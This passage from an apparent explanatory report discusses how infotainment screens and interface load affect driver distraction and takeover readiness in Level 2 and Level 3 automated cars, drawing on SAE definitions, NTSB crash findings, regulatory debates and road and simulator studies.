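# Infotainment and Interface Load in Automated Vehicles: Driver Distraction and Readiness to Take Over

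## What the driver of an automated car must still do

Driving automation is the sustained performance of part or all of the driving task by a vehicle's own hardware and software. Most cars with such automation still need a person in the driver's seat, either to supervise throughout or to take the wheel when the system reaches its limits. That person also has an infotainment system, with screens, controls and voice functions for navigation, media, messages, apps and vehicle settings. Interface load here means the demand that displays, controls, alerts and voice systems place on a driver's eyes, hands and thought. Whether this load endangers anyone depends first on what the driver still has to do, which differs considerably between cars that feel similar from the inside.

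### Who watches the road, and who is the fallback

Engineers and regulators mostly take their vocabulary from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere, with no human needed). It separates moving the car, by steering and controlling speed, from watching the road, which means detecting other vehicles, people and obstacles and responding to them. It also specifies who or what provides the fallback, which means acting when a component fails or when the car is about to leave the roads, speeds and weather for which its maker designed the feature. At Levels 2, 3 and 4, the car moves itself, and the levels differ in whether the human or the car watches the road and provides the fallback.

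| Level | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | The person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver | The driver | Supervises at every moment |
| 3, conditional automation | The car | The person, when asked | May look away but must take over on request |
| 4, high automation | The car | The car | Is a passenger |

A Level 2 feature recognises only some of what happens ahead. The driver has to notice the rest and correct the car at once, often with no alert. *Levels of Automation*, a public chart from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3, nobody has to monitor the automation while it runs. The person becomes a "fallback-ready user", able to drive and to respond to a takeover request, the car's signal to resume control. A Level 3 car keeps driving for at least several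 seconds after that signal. It may also be able to stop itself safely if no one responds, but only a Level 4 car can do so in every situation within its design limits. A Level 4 occupant can therefore watch a film without having to be ready to take over, so the conflict between screens and driving arises at Levels 2 and 3.

SAE International use a fire alarm to explain what a Level 3 user must do. A person can react to the alarm without monitoring it, as long as they are receptive, meaning able to turn their attention reliably and appropriately to a stimulus. Likewise, a Level 3 user should notice a front tyre bursting, because the car pulls hard to one side, but need not notice the glass dropping out of a door mirror. A sleeping person would hardly count as receptive. Someone absorbed in a film might, but how receptive they really are is an empirical question.

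An automation level describes the feature in use at a given moment, not the whole car. The same car can run at Level 3 in a traffic jam and need an ordinary driver a few minutes later, when the jam clears. The driver's conduct does not change the level, so a person who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver and is neglecting that job.

### The same film at two levels

BMW has offered both Level 2 and Level 3 systems, and the driver's duties differ between them. The Level 2 system, the Highway Assistant, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h. According to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, they must still watch the road, and a camera continuously checks that they do. The Level 3 option in the same announcement worked at up to 60 km/h on motorways with separated carriageways. While it was active, drivers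 could edit e-mails or stream video on the central display, provided they stayed ready to take over.

In both cases the driver's hands may be in the lap and the car may be holding its lane perfectly well. The difference lies in what the film displaces. At Level 3 it occupies attention that the car does not need until the request comes. At Level 2 the driver's attention is the only complete watch being kept on the road, and a film removes it. Brief glances are another matter: SAE International note that ordinary drivers sample the road well enough while tuning a radio or adjusting the heating, so monitoring has never meant an unbroken stare. A feature film cannot be followed in glances of that sort. (SAE's levels are technical categories and grant no permission. Whether a driver may lawfully watch depends on the country.)

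Level 3 remains rare, and in Europe carmakers have recently pulled back from it. In February 2026 heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reported that BMW would drop the option from the revised 7 Series because of limited customer benefit and weak demand. Mercedes had already made the same decision for the S-Class. Both companies turned to systems sold as "Level 2+" or "2++", but SAE's standard contains no such levels, and the driver of these cars remains fully responsible. The retreat may be temporary, since WardsAuto reported that Mercedes is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. TechNode's *China grants market access to its first batch of L3 autonomous driving* (2025) reported that China's industry ministry had approved the first two Level 3 models for pilot operation in parts of Beijing and Chongqing. Volkswagen has since obtained a permit to test Level 3 cars in Hefei, though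 Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, points out that the permit does not allow it to sell them. In the United States, according to NHTSA, every vehicle on sale requires the driver's full attention at all times.

The ordinary driver of a partly automated car uses a Level 2 system, but much of the research on taking back control concerns Level 3. Results from one level do not necessarily apply to the other.

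### One takeover, from request to stable driving

Suppose a Level 3 car is moving through heavy motorway traffic at 60 km/h while its driver watches a video on the central screen. A crash blocks the lane ahead, which is more than the automation can handle (the system limit). The car detects the crash from about 117 metres away and issues a takeover request with a chime and a message.

When the takeover chime sounds, the driver looks from the video to the road, then puts their hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedal. Meanwhile, the driver works out what is wrong. For example, the lane is blocked and the car in front is braking, so the driver checks the side mirror for a gap to the left. The driver then deliberately steers or brakes for the first time, changes lane and, some seconds later, is driving steadily in the new lane. Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for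 measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, divide this sequence into orientation, initiation of the manoeuvre and its execution. The steps overlap in practice. The driver's hands can be on the wheel well before the driver understands the scene, so a fast reaction does not by itself show that the driver is ready to take over.

**Takeover time** is the interval from the request to the driver's first intervention. The international standard ISO 21959 ends the interval at "the start of manual driving". *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, finds that researchers interpret this phrase in two ways. Some end the interval at motor readiness, the first visible sign of physical re-engagement, such as hands returning to the wheel or a finger pressing the button for manual mode. Others use the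 first conscious input, commonly a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer conscious input, because the time to reach motor readiness hardly varies between situations and may be largely reflex. A study that measures only until the hands reach the wheel could therefore miss a delay in the driver's understanding.

Even studies that time a takeover until the driver's input differ in how large that input must be. Cao and colleagues examined 71 papers on Level 3 takeovers and found thresholds from 0.25 to 10 degrees for steering and from 0.036% to 10% of pedal travel for braking. The same turn of the wheel would therefore yield different takeover times under the lowest and highest steering thresholds. Thirty of the papers measured the time until the driver switched off the automation, and 25 measured the time until the first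 manoeuvre. At Level 2, the car may not request a takeover, in which case timing has to start at the critical event, for example when the vehicle begins to drift out of its lane.

**Time budget** is the time available between the request and the point at which the automation reaches its limit or a collision would occur. It follows from distance and speed, on the assumption that the car holds its lane and its present speed:

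time budget = distance to the limit ÷ speed

At 60 km/h a car covers 16.7 metres a second, so 117 metres give the driver in the example 7 seconds. At 120 km/h the same distance would give 3.5 seconds. Experimenters often set a time budget of 7 seconds for distracted drivers, though the recommendations that Liang and colleagues collected run from 5 to 15 seconds. If the driver first steers after 3 seconds, 4 remain to finish the manoeuvre, and whether the takeover ends well often depends on this remaining time. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so a budget that suits the mean driver may be too short for a considerable minority. But if the budget is very long, a driver who sees nothing wrong ahead may dismiss the request as a false alarm.

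**Takeover quality** describes how safely the driver controls the car after intervening. Researchers count collisions, but these are rare even in a simulator, so they rely more on safety margins and smoothness. The most common margin is time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres a second gives 3 seconds. Other measures include hard braking, abrupt steering and how far the car wanders within its lane. These measures can conflict. Liang and colleagues cite one study that treats a long minimum time to collision as a sign of quality, and another that disputes this because drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly. A driver who brakes hard in dense traffic keeps a good distance from the obstacle but may surprise the driver behind.

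**Situation awareness** means knowing what is around the car, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. In the example, it means realising that the lane is closed, not just seeing brake lights. **Takeover readiness** is how able a driver is to take over safely and in time at a given moment. Takeover time and quality describe a completed takeover, while readiness is the driver's state before any request. No instrument measures readiness directly, but a driver monitoring system, usually a cabin camera, can estimate it from where the driver is looking and whether the driver is alert. Liang and colleagues rate gaze and physical posture as well-validated predictors of takeover time. Bodily signals such as heart rate are harder to interpret.

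### What the cabin contains

The instrument display behind the steering wheel shows speed, warnings and, in an automated car, the state of the automation. The central touchscreen is used for navigation, media, phone calls and, in many recent models, heating and other functions that once had their own knobs. A head-up display projects a few items onto the windscreen or a small pane in front of it, so that the driver can read them with their eyes near the road. Some cars add a screen for the front passenger, which the driver may also be able to see. Phone mirroring, such as Apple CarPlay or Android Auto, puts a phone's apps on the central screen. Because that screen is fixed in the car, the driver does not have to put it down before taking over, as they would a handheld phone or tablet.

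Feder (2026) reports in *GM Just Laid Out Its Entire Future* that General Motors plans to launch an AI voice assistant under its OnStar brand in the 2027 Cadillac Lyriq. Drivers will be able to ask it what an earlier warning sound meant. This is a sensible feature, but it also suggests that modern cars produce a lot of sounds and symbols.

Some of those signals come from the automation. In the 7 Series, symbols behind the steering wheel showed whether Level 3 was available, a button on the wheel switched it on and off, and lights and sounds announced a takeover. Drivers of a car with more than one level of automation need such signals to know which duty currently applies. The signals add to the interface load, and they must get the attention of a driver who may be looking at another screen.

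Distraction is the diversion of attention from driving, and it takes three forms. Visual distraction takes the eyes off the road, manual distraction takes the hands off the controls, and cognitive distraction takes the mind off the task. Typing a message involves all three. A film on a fixed screen occupies the eyes and the mind but leaves the hands free, and a conversation with a voice assistant may occupy only the mind. When the car steers itself, having empty hands off the wheel does no immediate harm, but a driver holding a phone is slower to take the wheel when the car needs steering. Visual and cognitive distraction are still a direct breach of duty at Level 2, because the driver must watch and understand the road.

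### How researchers produce the evidence

Most takeover experiments use a driving simulator, a real or mock cabin in front of projected traffic. Researchers can safely present every participant with the same blocked lane after the same ten minutes of video, while cameras track their eyes and sensors record their pedal use. But participants know that no one can get hurt, and they generally expect something to happen. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, so it is safer to use simulator times to compare conditions than to set design values for the road.

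On a test track, the car, its motion and its braking are real, and the obstacle is usually made of foam, but the road is empty and the number of participants is small. To study automation in traffic before a suitable system exists, researchers can use the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which they tell participants that the car is driving itself while a hidden human drives it, for instance from behind a partition with a second set of controls. This method shows how people behave when they trust the automation, but researchers cannot safely stage a real emergency among other road users.

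In naturalistic studies, researchers fit cameras and recorders to cars and let people drive them for weeks or months without staging any events. This is the best way to find out how often drivers actually look at screens. However, drivers choose when to switch the automation on, and they may well choose easy roads, so a difference between automated and manual driving may reflect the road as much as the automation. Crashes are also so rare that these studies often have to count near-misses or long glances instead.

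Crash investigators reconstruct crashes from wreckage, vehicle data and sometimes phone records. They can establish that a particular driver was playing a game when the car left its lane. But they investigate only crashes, and no one can calculate how much the game raised the risk without also knowing how many drivers played and arrived safely.

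## Four views on screens in cars that partly drive themselves

Almost everyone who works on the problem accepts that a driver absorbed in a screen is less aware of the road, but they disagree about what to do. Some would restrict the screen. Others would let drivers use it under conditions the car enforces. Some researchers suspect that a driver with a little to do is safer than one with nothing to do. Others think the screen is the wrong thing to argue about, because no car should depend on a person to supervise it or take over. Several organisations hold more than one of these views, often one for Level 2 and another for Level 3.

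### Restrict the screen

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. A car ahead had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda, but neither the Ford's driver nor its systems braked or steered. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such crashes and recommends changes but cannot impose them. According to its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the infotainment system had distracted the Ford's driver, who also relied too heavily on the automation. The driver looked away repeatedly, and the cabin camera did not prevent this because a brief glance at the road reset the timer on its distraction alert.

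Advocates of restriction argue that if only the driver has a duty to watch the whole road, cars should not have screens that invite the driver to look away. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, applied this reasoning to herself in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*. She often uses her car's adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, but avoids the lane-centring function, which would also steer, explaining, "I know my own limitations: I will get distracted." Funk (2026) reported in *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer* that Homendy told the hearing people come to rely on hands-free systems and end up watching their phones and infotainment screens more than the road.

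Restricting these functions has a drawback, since drivers like them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, sees no safety benefit from Level 2 systems to weigh against their misuse. If the systems prevented a great many crashes, it might be worth tolerating some misuse so that more people would use them. IIHS president David Harkey calls partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, Jessica Jermakian, who directs the institute's vehicle research, said of adaptive cruise control and lane centring, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology." Harkey doubts that reminders can solve the problem of misuse. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, he said that people who learn that paying attention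 means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that.

The most specific demands about the screen itself come from people who had manual driving in mind. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the research arm of an American motoring association, commissioned tests of 30 cars from the 2017 model year and found none whose infotainment system placed a low demand on the driver. The foundation's *Visual and Cognitive Demands of Using In-Vehicle Information Systems* (2017) urges carmakers to block text messaging and navigation entry while the car is moving, which "would be a huge step forward". It also says the remaining features should be no more demanding than listening to the radio or an audiobook. Jake Nelson, AAA's director of traffic safety, called the faults "solvable problems" in Augusta Free Press, because US regulators had already published voluntary guidelines that recommend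 such lockouts. Transport Canada's guidelines have a broader rule: "It should not be possible to do non-driving visual tasks" while driving.

These demands also apply at Level 2, because the driver must still watch the road, but not at Level 3. Advocates of restriction seldom claim otherwise.

European calls for restriction concern the automation as much as the screen. *New warning on infotainment screen distraction* (2024), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit group in Brussels, describes touchscreens as "extremely detrimental to driver attention", citing a Norwegian study with 44 drivers. ETSC's earlier *Mandatory distraction warning systems won’t detect most important types of distraction* (2023) objects that the European Union's draft specification for distraction warnings covered long looks at the lap or feet but not at the dashboard, where the touchscreen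 is. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, ETSC's automation expert, Frank Mütze (2024), asks governments to prohibit hands-off driving at Level 2, along with lane changes that the car starts by itself, until scientists agree that they are safe. Rules already adopted for Level 2 let a driver look away for up to five seconds, two and a half times what he considers the safe limit.

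The San Antonio crash supports the case for restriction well, but the NTSB also investigated a second crash that gives it less support. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars at 72 mph and killed both their drivers. The Mach-E's driver was impaired and speeding, and had probably been using a phone. Locking the car's own screen would not have stopped the driver from using a phone, and could conceivably lead drivers to use their phones more often.

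### Permit it, with conditions

People who would permit screen use mostly have Level 3 in mind, where a film does no harm until the takeover request arrives. BMW's Level 3 option rested on this reasoning, and the United Nations wrote it into a regulation for Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS), which are Level 3 systems for motorways. The British research company TRL examined that regulation for the UK's Department for Transport. Kinnear, Stuttard and colleagues (2020), in *Safe performance of other activities in conditionally automated vehicles*, describe what it requires of the car:

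- It checks at least every 30 seconds that the driver is available, using two or more signs such as hand position, blink rate or use of the controls. A driver who seems unavailable gets a warning and, after 15 seconds without a response, a takeover request.
- When it issues a takeover request, it suspends whatever is on the built-in displays.
- The driver then has at least 10 seconds to respond. Within the first four, the car adds sound or vibration to the warning.
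- If nobody takes over, it brings itself to a stop in its lane.

The best argument for permitting the built-in screen is that drivers without it may often use a phone instead, and the car can switch off its own display but not a phone. Kinnear and colleagues cite a simulator trial in which 49 people made five commutes at Level 3 and could spend the automated part as they liked. Four in five used a smartphone at some point in the week. Kinnear and colleagues therefore call routing everything through the infotainment system the "obvious alternative" to handheld devices. This also matches how the law treats phones in manual driving.

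They found no clear evidence of which tasks are safe at Level 3, and their qualified optimism applied only to traffic at up to 60 km/h. They thought higher speeds brought significant risks. ALKS rules have since expanded to cover speeds up to 130 km/h. In ten seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, and it has to keep driving competently the whole way. The availability check is also limited, because blink rate and hand position can show that a driver is awake and in the seat, but not whether the driver is aware of what the traffic is doing.

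A bolder version of the view holds that even at Level 2, a camera can keep a supervising driver attentive enough in a cabin full of distractions. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system that allows hands-off driving. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* summarises RDW's explanation that the driver remains legally responsible, the car tracks the driver's eyes, and persistent inattention leads to warnings and then to a temporary suspension of the feature. Nobody in this exchange defends watching films.

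Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page on the evidence for its European exemption, reports that the monitoring system had warned drivers in North America in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million automated lane changes. The company takes this as a sign of "high driver attentiveness". But the system can warn only about inattention that its camera recognises. The failure of Ford's camera in San Antonio shows why an absence of warnings is weak evidence of attention, although that camera is a different product and its failure does not show that Tesla's misses anything.

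### Keep the driver occupied

Some human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, worry about drivers who have nothing to do. People perform badly when a task demands too much of them, but also when it demands too little, a condition psychologists call underload. Kinnear and colleagues, who cite 2012 work on underload by Neubauer, Matthews, Langheim and Saxby, consider it a more natural worry at Level 3 than overload, because a person whose car is driving itself is not doing two jobs at once. After a long automated stretch, the greater danger may be that the driver's mind has slowed down.

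A driver reading the news is awake and can respond to a chime, but one who has sat through 40 minutes of motorway with nothing to do may be half asleep and would need to wake up first. In the simulator trial of five commutes, which had no driver monitoring, one participant slept on the Wednesday and two on the Friday, although the automated part of each drive lasted only about 23 minutes. On this reasoning, banning every non-driving task at Level 3 might reduce distraction but make more drivers drowsy.

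The argument favours moderate activity, but nobody has defined what counts as moderate. Kinnear and colleagues suggest that tasks which let the driver glance up now and then preserve some situation awareness, whereas a film holds the eyes for too long. At Level 2, where the driver must keep watching the road, the argument can support only activities that leave the eyes free, such as a podcast or a conversation, and not video on the central display. It also compares occupied drivers with drivers who have been idle for a long time. An occupied driver may well be slower than a fresh driver who has watched the road for five minutes, but still quicker than that driver would be after an hour of idleness. An experiment with a short automated drive could therefore find that tasks do harm without contradicting these researchers' claim.

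However, a driver can be awake without knowing what is happening on the road. A lively game could keep a driver alert for an hour and still leave them unaware of the surrounding traffic.

### Stop relying on the driver

Google decided to build cars that need no human intervention after watching its own employees use prototypes. In 2012 its self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, lent the prototypes to employees for the motorway part of their commutes. The volunteers promised in writing to pay attention the whole time and knew that cameras were filming them. In its public monthly report of October 2015, the project described how quickly they came to trust the car. One man, travelling at 65 mph, turned round to search the back seat for his laptop to charge his phone. Google considered features that would keep drivers engaged but gave up on the idea.

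This anecdote comes from a company that had already chosen its product, and it includes no counts. It still bears directly on the screen, because the man was distracted by a laptop rather than an infotainment system, despite a signed promise and a camera. If his behaviour is typical, neither a lockout nor a well-designed display addresses the underlying cause of distraction.

The more systematic evidence comes from aviation. In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (2016), Casner, Hutchins and Norman drew on cockpit research in which even trained pilots let their minds wander once the aircraft was flying itself. They saw the greatest difficulty in the stages where a car does most of the driving but still needs a person. Homendy also cited aviation research. She told the NTSB's hearing that "humans are poorly suited for automation monitoring tasks" and described a 2001 study in which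 air traffic controllers detected conflicts between aircraft less well when they only monitored the airspace than when they actively controlled it. The difference was larger in heavy traffic.

Mütze discusses a study of Tesla drivers which suggested that they stayed attentive because the system made mistakes so often. If that is right, drivers will become less attentive when a Level 2 system rarely fails, and a system that keeps them alert must fail regularly, which no regulator could accept as a design. Because humans are bad at monitoring the car, the usual remedy is to monitor them with a camera. Mütze is unconvinced by this too, since a camera can track where drivers look but can't show whether they are concentrating on the road. He also thinks it unfair to hold drivers responsible for manoeuvres that the car performs, when nobody has trained them to supervise it.

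Mütze doesn't go as far as Google, though. He would rather have Level 3, where the system is responsible while it drives, than an ever more capable Level 2. A Level 3 car still needs someone to answer the takeover request, and Google set out to remove that dependence. Homendy, with the same evidence about human monitors, switches off her lane centring. So the finding that people supervise badly is not enough by itself to decide whether cars should stop relying on humans for safety or have less automation.

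Results from driverless cars have strengthened the case for removing the human. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that, in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Harkey said that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". His position has shifted considerably since March 2023, when he told a Capitol Hill briefing, "We do not believe in the promise of technology to completely replace drivers" (IIHS, 2023).

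However, the comparison is between Waymo and people in general, not attentive drivers using a good Level 2 system. It also covers only a taxi service in four cities, which does not help someone driving their own partly automated car where no driverless service operates.

### What a thousand specialists think

A survey published in July 2026 appeared to show that the transport profession backs the advocates of restriction. Economist Enterprise, a division of The Economist Group, questioned more than 1,000 specialists in transport policy, infrastructure, manufacturing and technology, and more than 5,000 ordinary road users, in ten car-producing countries. The Italian brake maker Brembo paid for the survey. Claims Journal carried the Reuters report as *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026). Thirty per cent of the specialists named misunderstanding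 or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems in transport. Asked separately about risks in how people interact with vehicles, 24% chose distracting in-vehicle features.

The two percentages come from different questions, so adding them together doesn't show that more than half of the specialists blame screens and automation. Each is also a minority; for example, 70% of the specialists put something other than misuse first. The headlines left out most of this. Il Sole 24 Ore's *ADAS and infotainment systems are the biggest dangers for motorists* presented the answers as a ranking of dangers (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems).

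A survey of this kind can show what worries people in the trade but not what causes crashes. Homendy lists impaired driving, speeding and distraction as the three biggest contributors to crashes in the United States, without a separate category for misuse of driver assistance. The specialists may have been thinking of the future, or of what their own work could change. Industrial Automation India's *Nine in ten people feel safe on the road* (2026) reprints a press release reporting that only 3% of them regarded mechanical failure as a leading cause, a result favourable to a brake manufacturer.

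The specialists' answers about advertising are probably more useful, because many of them have inside knowledge of the industry. Sixty-five per cent thought that advertising may overstate what driver-assistance systems can do, and 62% thought it implies that drivers need to pay less attention. These answers lend some support to the idea that drivers misjudge their duty before they touch the screen. But the figures don't distinguish Level 2 from Level 3, or a fixed screen from a phone, and the views differ on those distinctions.

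### Where the views predict different things

Part of the disagreement is about values. Mütze's complaint about fairness would apply even if supervised cars rarely crashed, and no experiment can determine how much convenience is worth a given risk. But much of the disagreement is factual, and the table lists five questions that evidence could answer, along with what each view implies about them. Some entries follow from a view's reasoning, though its holders have not stated them explicitly.

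| Question | Restrict the screen | Permit it, with conditions | Keep the driver occupied | Stop relying on the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do drivers turn to screens more when the car helps to drive? | Yes, and more so as they get used to it | Yes, but monitoring can keep it within limits | Yes, partly from boredom | Yes, and without a screen they find something else |
| How much does a fixed screen delay a takeover? | Enough to cause crashes at Level 2, where there may be no request | Less than a phone does, and by less than the time budget | Less than drowsiness does | Too much for the slowest drivers, whatever the average |
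| Is a prompt takeover a safe one? | Not if the driver has missed what led up to it | Usually, if the request comes early enough | More often if the driver was alert beforehand | Often not, since control returns before understanding |
| Is an occupied driver readier than an idle one? | No, an idle driver at least sees the road | Not a central claim | Yes, after a long automated stretch and with a moderate task | Neither is ready reliably |
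| Can warnings, lockouts and cameras restore readiness? | Lockouts help, but drivers learn to get round reminders | Yes, and the case for permission depends on it | Only if they also deal with drowsiness | In part, but never dependably |

How demanding the interface is matters especially to the first two views. If a voice command or a simpler menu cuts the load to the level of a car radio, the AAA Foundation's own standard would allow it, and the case for restriction would cover only video, text and other tasks that no design can make brief. But if even well-designed controls take the driver's mind off the road for long periods, a rule based only on where the driver is looking will permit too much.

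The level of automation also matters. A finding that film-watchers take over safely after a 10-second request would support allowing video at Level 3. It would not weaken the case for restricting it at Level 2, where a driver gets no such warning of a stationary car in the lane. Conversely, the San Antonio crash is not an argument against video in a car that actually monitors the road.

The prediction about phones may be the hardest to check. Whether a lockout makes drivers safer depends on what they do next, and a study that measures only use of the built-in screen would count a driver who picks up a phone as a success.

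## Whether drivers use screens more when the car helps to drive

Drivers look away from the road more when a Level 2 system is steering and controlling speed. It is harder to establish that they use screens more, because they may be looking at the touchscreen, a phone, a passenger or the scenery. Researchers disagreed for years about whether drivers looked away more at all, so Vasta and Biondi (2025) statistically pooled the results of 41 studies in a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. The studies compared Level 2 driving with manual driving, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, and had 1,482 participants in all.

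The studies measured different things, such as seconds of glancing or how often a driver picked up a phone. To combine them, Vasta and Biondi divided the average change between the two modes by the spread of the results. By convention, a change of 0.2 on this scale is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the table, a positive number means drivers showed more of the behaviour with Level 2 on, and the confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

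| Outcome | Samples | Change with Level 2 on | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the road | 17 | +0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Non-driving tasks, all studies | 10 | +0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Non-driving tasks, simulators only | 3 | +0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Non-driving tasks, real roads only | 7 | +0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |
| Mental workload | 26 | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |

The increase in looking away is the best supported of these results. It did not differ significantly between simulators and real roads, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results. Looks at the instrument panel rose the most (0.66). Some of those looks were probably part of the driving task, since many cars use the panel to show whether the automation is on. But looks at other places off the road rose too (0.40).

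The result for non-driving tasks is much weaker. The overall increase comes mainly from three simulator samples, where drivers could play with a tablet at no risk. On real roads the average change was small and could be zero. There were also signs of publication bias, which would inflate the pooled figure. Vasta and Biondi call this evidence preliminary but still conclude that drivers take on more tasks, which goes a little further than the road data allow. Those data don't rule out a modest increase, though. In most of the road studies, researchers monitored drivers or restricted their phone use, which would tend to hide one.

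The workload result is surprising because the usual explanation for screen use is that automation leaves drivers with attention to spare. An earlier meta-analysis by de Winter, Happee, Martens and Stanton (2014) found that manual driving was harder work than automated driving. But as Vasta and Biondi point out, it used only drivers' own ratings, drew mostly on simulator studies and included systems far more capable than Level 2. Supervising a Level 2 car itself takes effort. The result also depends on how workload is measured. Drivers' ratings leaned towards manual driving being harder, reaction-time tests suggested slightly more workload with the automation on, and bodily measures such as heart rate showed no difference. A study that used only one of these measures could have reached any of three conclusions, which partly explains why the literature looked so contradictory.

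In five studies that collected workload ratings, drivers had a second task in both manual and assisted driving, and they rated manual driving as clearly more demanding (0.58). In the twelve studies without a second task, the ratings hardly differed. A second task apparently feels easier when the car is steering, which gives drivers a reason to take one on, such as using a screen, even if supervising the car is not restful.

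### Longer trials on real roads

Habits take time to form, so an hour's drive with a researcher in the next seat may miss them. In an early IIHS trial, ten volunteers each spent four weeks driving a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* that drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to seem disengaged at the end of the month than at the start.

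That figure comes from Reagan's measure of disengagement, which counted taking both hands off the wheel as well as handling phones and controls, so it does not show that screen use doubled. A large rise in hands-free driving accounts for part of the result. For visual and manual tasks alone, Vasta and Biondi list no overall difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving in this trial, although drivers did handle their phones more with the system on in the second half of the month.

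Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, repeated the analysis with 29 drivers from the Boston area, who each used the same model of car for four weeks between 2016 and 2019. Analysts coded video of everything the drivers did on motorways at more than 25 mph. This time, according to IIHS, drivers ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it, whether they used the system a lot or hardly at all. The first 20 volunteers were more distracted with Pilot Assist in the second two weeks than in the first. The last nine were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used it throughout the month.

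Volvo had updated its software twice by the time the last nine volunteers took part, and the lane-centring worked in more places. The researchers had also recruited these nine for heavy motorway driving and stressed the system's benefits in training, whereas earlier volunteers had heard more about its limits. Any of these changes could have produced the difference, and Reagan said that the team could not attribute it to the software.

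In a parallel study, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab had 14 people who had never used partial automation drive a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered a little more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, and set off 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. The count overstates their inattention, because in about half the cases the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Still, the rate of initial warnings per 1,000 miles rose by 26% between the first week and the fourth. As the weeks passed, drivers also spent a larger share of the seconds around the warnings looking away and doing other things. Since the study concentrated on those seconds, it can't show how distracted drivers were for the rest of the drive, or whether they would have behaved better without Autopilot.

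Both projects, like other road studies, suggest that experience with automation matters. Naujoks and colleagues (2016), with 32 drivers, and Solís-Marcos and colleagues (2018), with 23, found that only drivers already used to automation did more non-driving tasks when it was on. Dunn and colleagues (2021), at Virginia Tech, analysed two samples. In one, of 30 drivers, people were more likely to do visual or manual tasks with Level 2 on, and their eyes were off the road for a larger share of the time. In the other, of 120 drivers, neither measure changed. Dunn and colleagues attribute increased distraction to experience, because they think people who know a system well come to trust it too much. If they are right, trials with beginners will tend to underestimate how distracted owners are, and most trials have used beginners.

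### The built-in screen and the phone

Only a few of these studies identify which device the driver was using. Two road studies measured looks at the touchscreen directly. Gaspar and Carney (2019) followed ten drivers over five days and found that both the average and the longest looks at the touchscreen and instrument display lasted longer with Level 2 on. But the average total time with eyes off the road did not change, so the drivers seem to have taken longer looks at the screen without looking away from the road more overall. Biondi and Jajo (2024) recorded 30 mostly young drivers for about 80 minutes each. With Level 2 on, total time looking at the touchscreen, the length of each look, and total time with eyes off the road all increased.

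The NTSB cites studies by Gaspar and Carney and by Morando and colleagues (2021) as evidence that drivers look away from the road for longer at a time at Level 2. Long looks are the main concern because a driver can miss the whole start of an emergency during one.

The evidence on phones comes from longer trials. Noble and colleagues (2021) recorded 19 drivers for up to a year. With the automation on, the drivers looked away more often and for longer in total, but they did not do more visual tasks overall. The exception was phone browsing, which was more likely with Level 2. The early Volvo trial had similar results, with no general increase but more phone handling later in the month.

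Reagan and colleagues published figures comparing the two devices. The table gives the percentage of motorway driving time spent on each activity. The centre stack is the screen and controls in the middle of the dashboard.

| Activity | Before the software updates (10 drivers) | Between the updates (10 drivers) | After both updates (9 drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a phone | 1.9 | 0.8 | 9.0 |
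| Manipulating a phone | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Operating the centre stack | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Operating controls on the steering wheel | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
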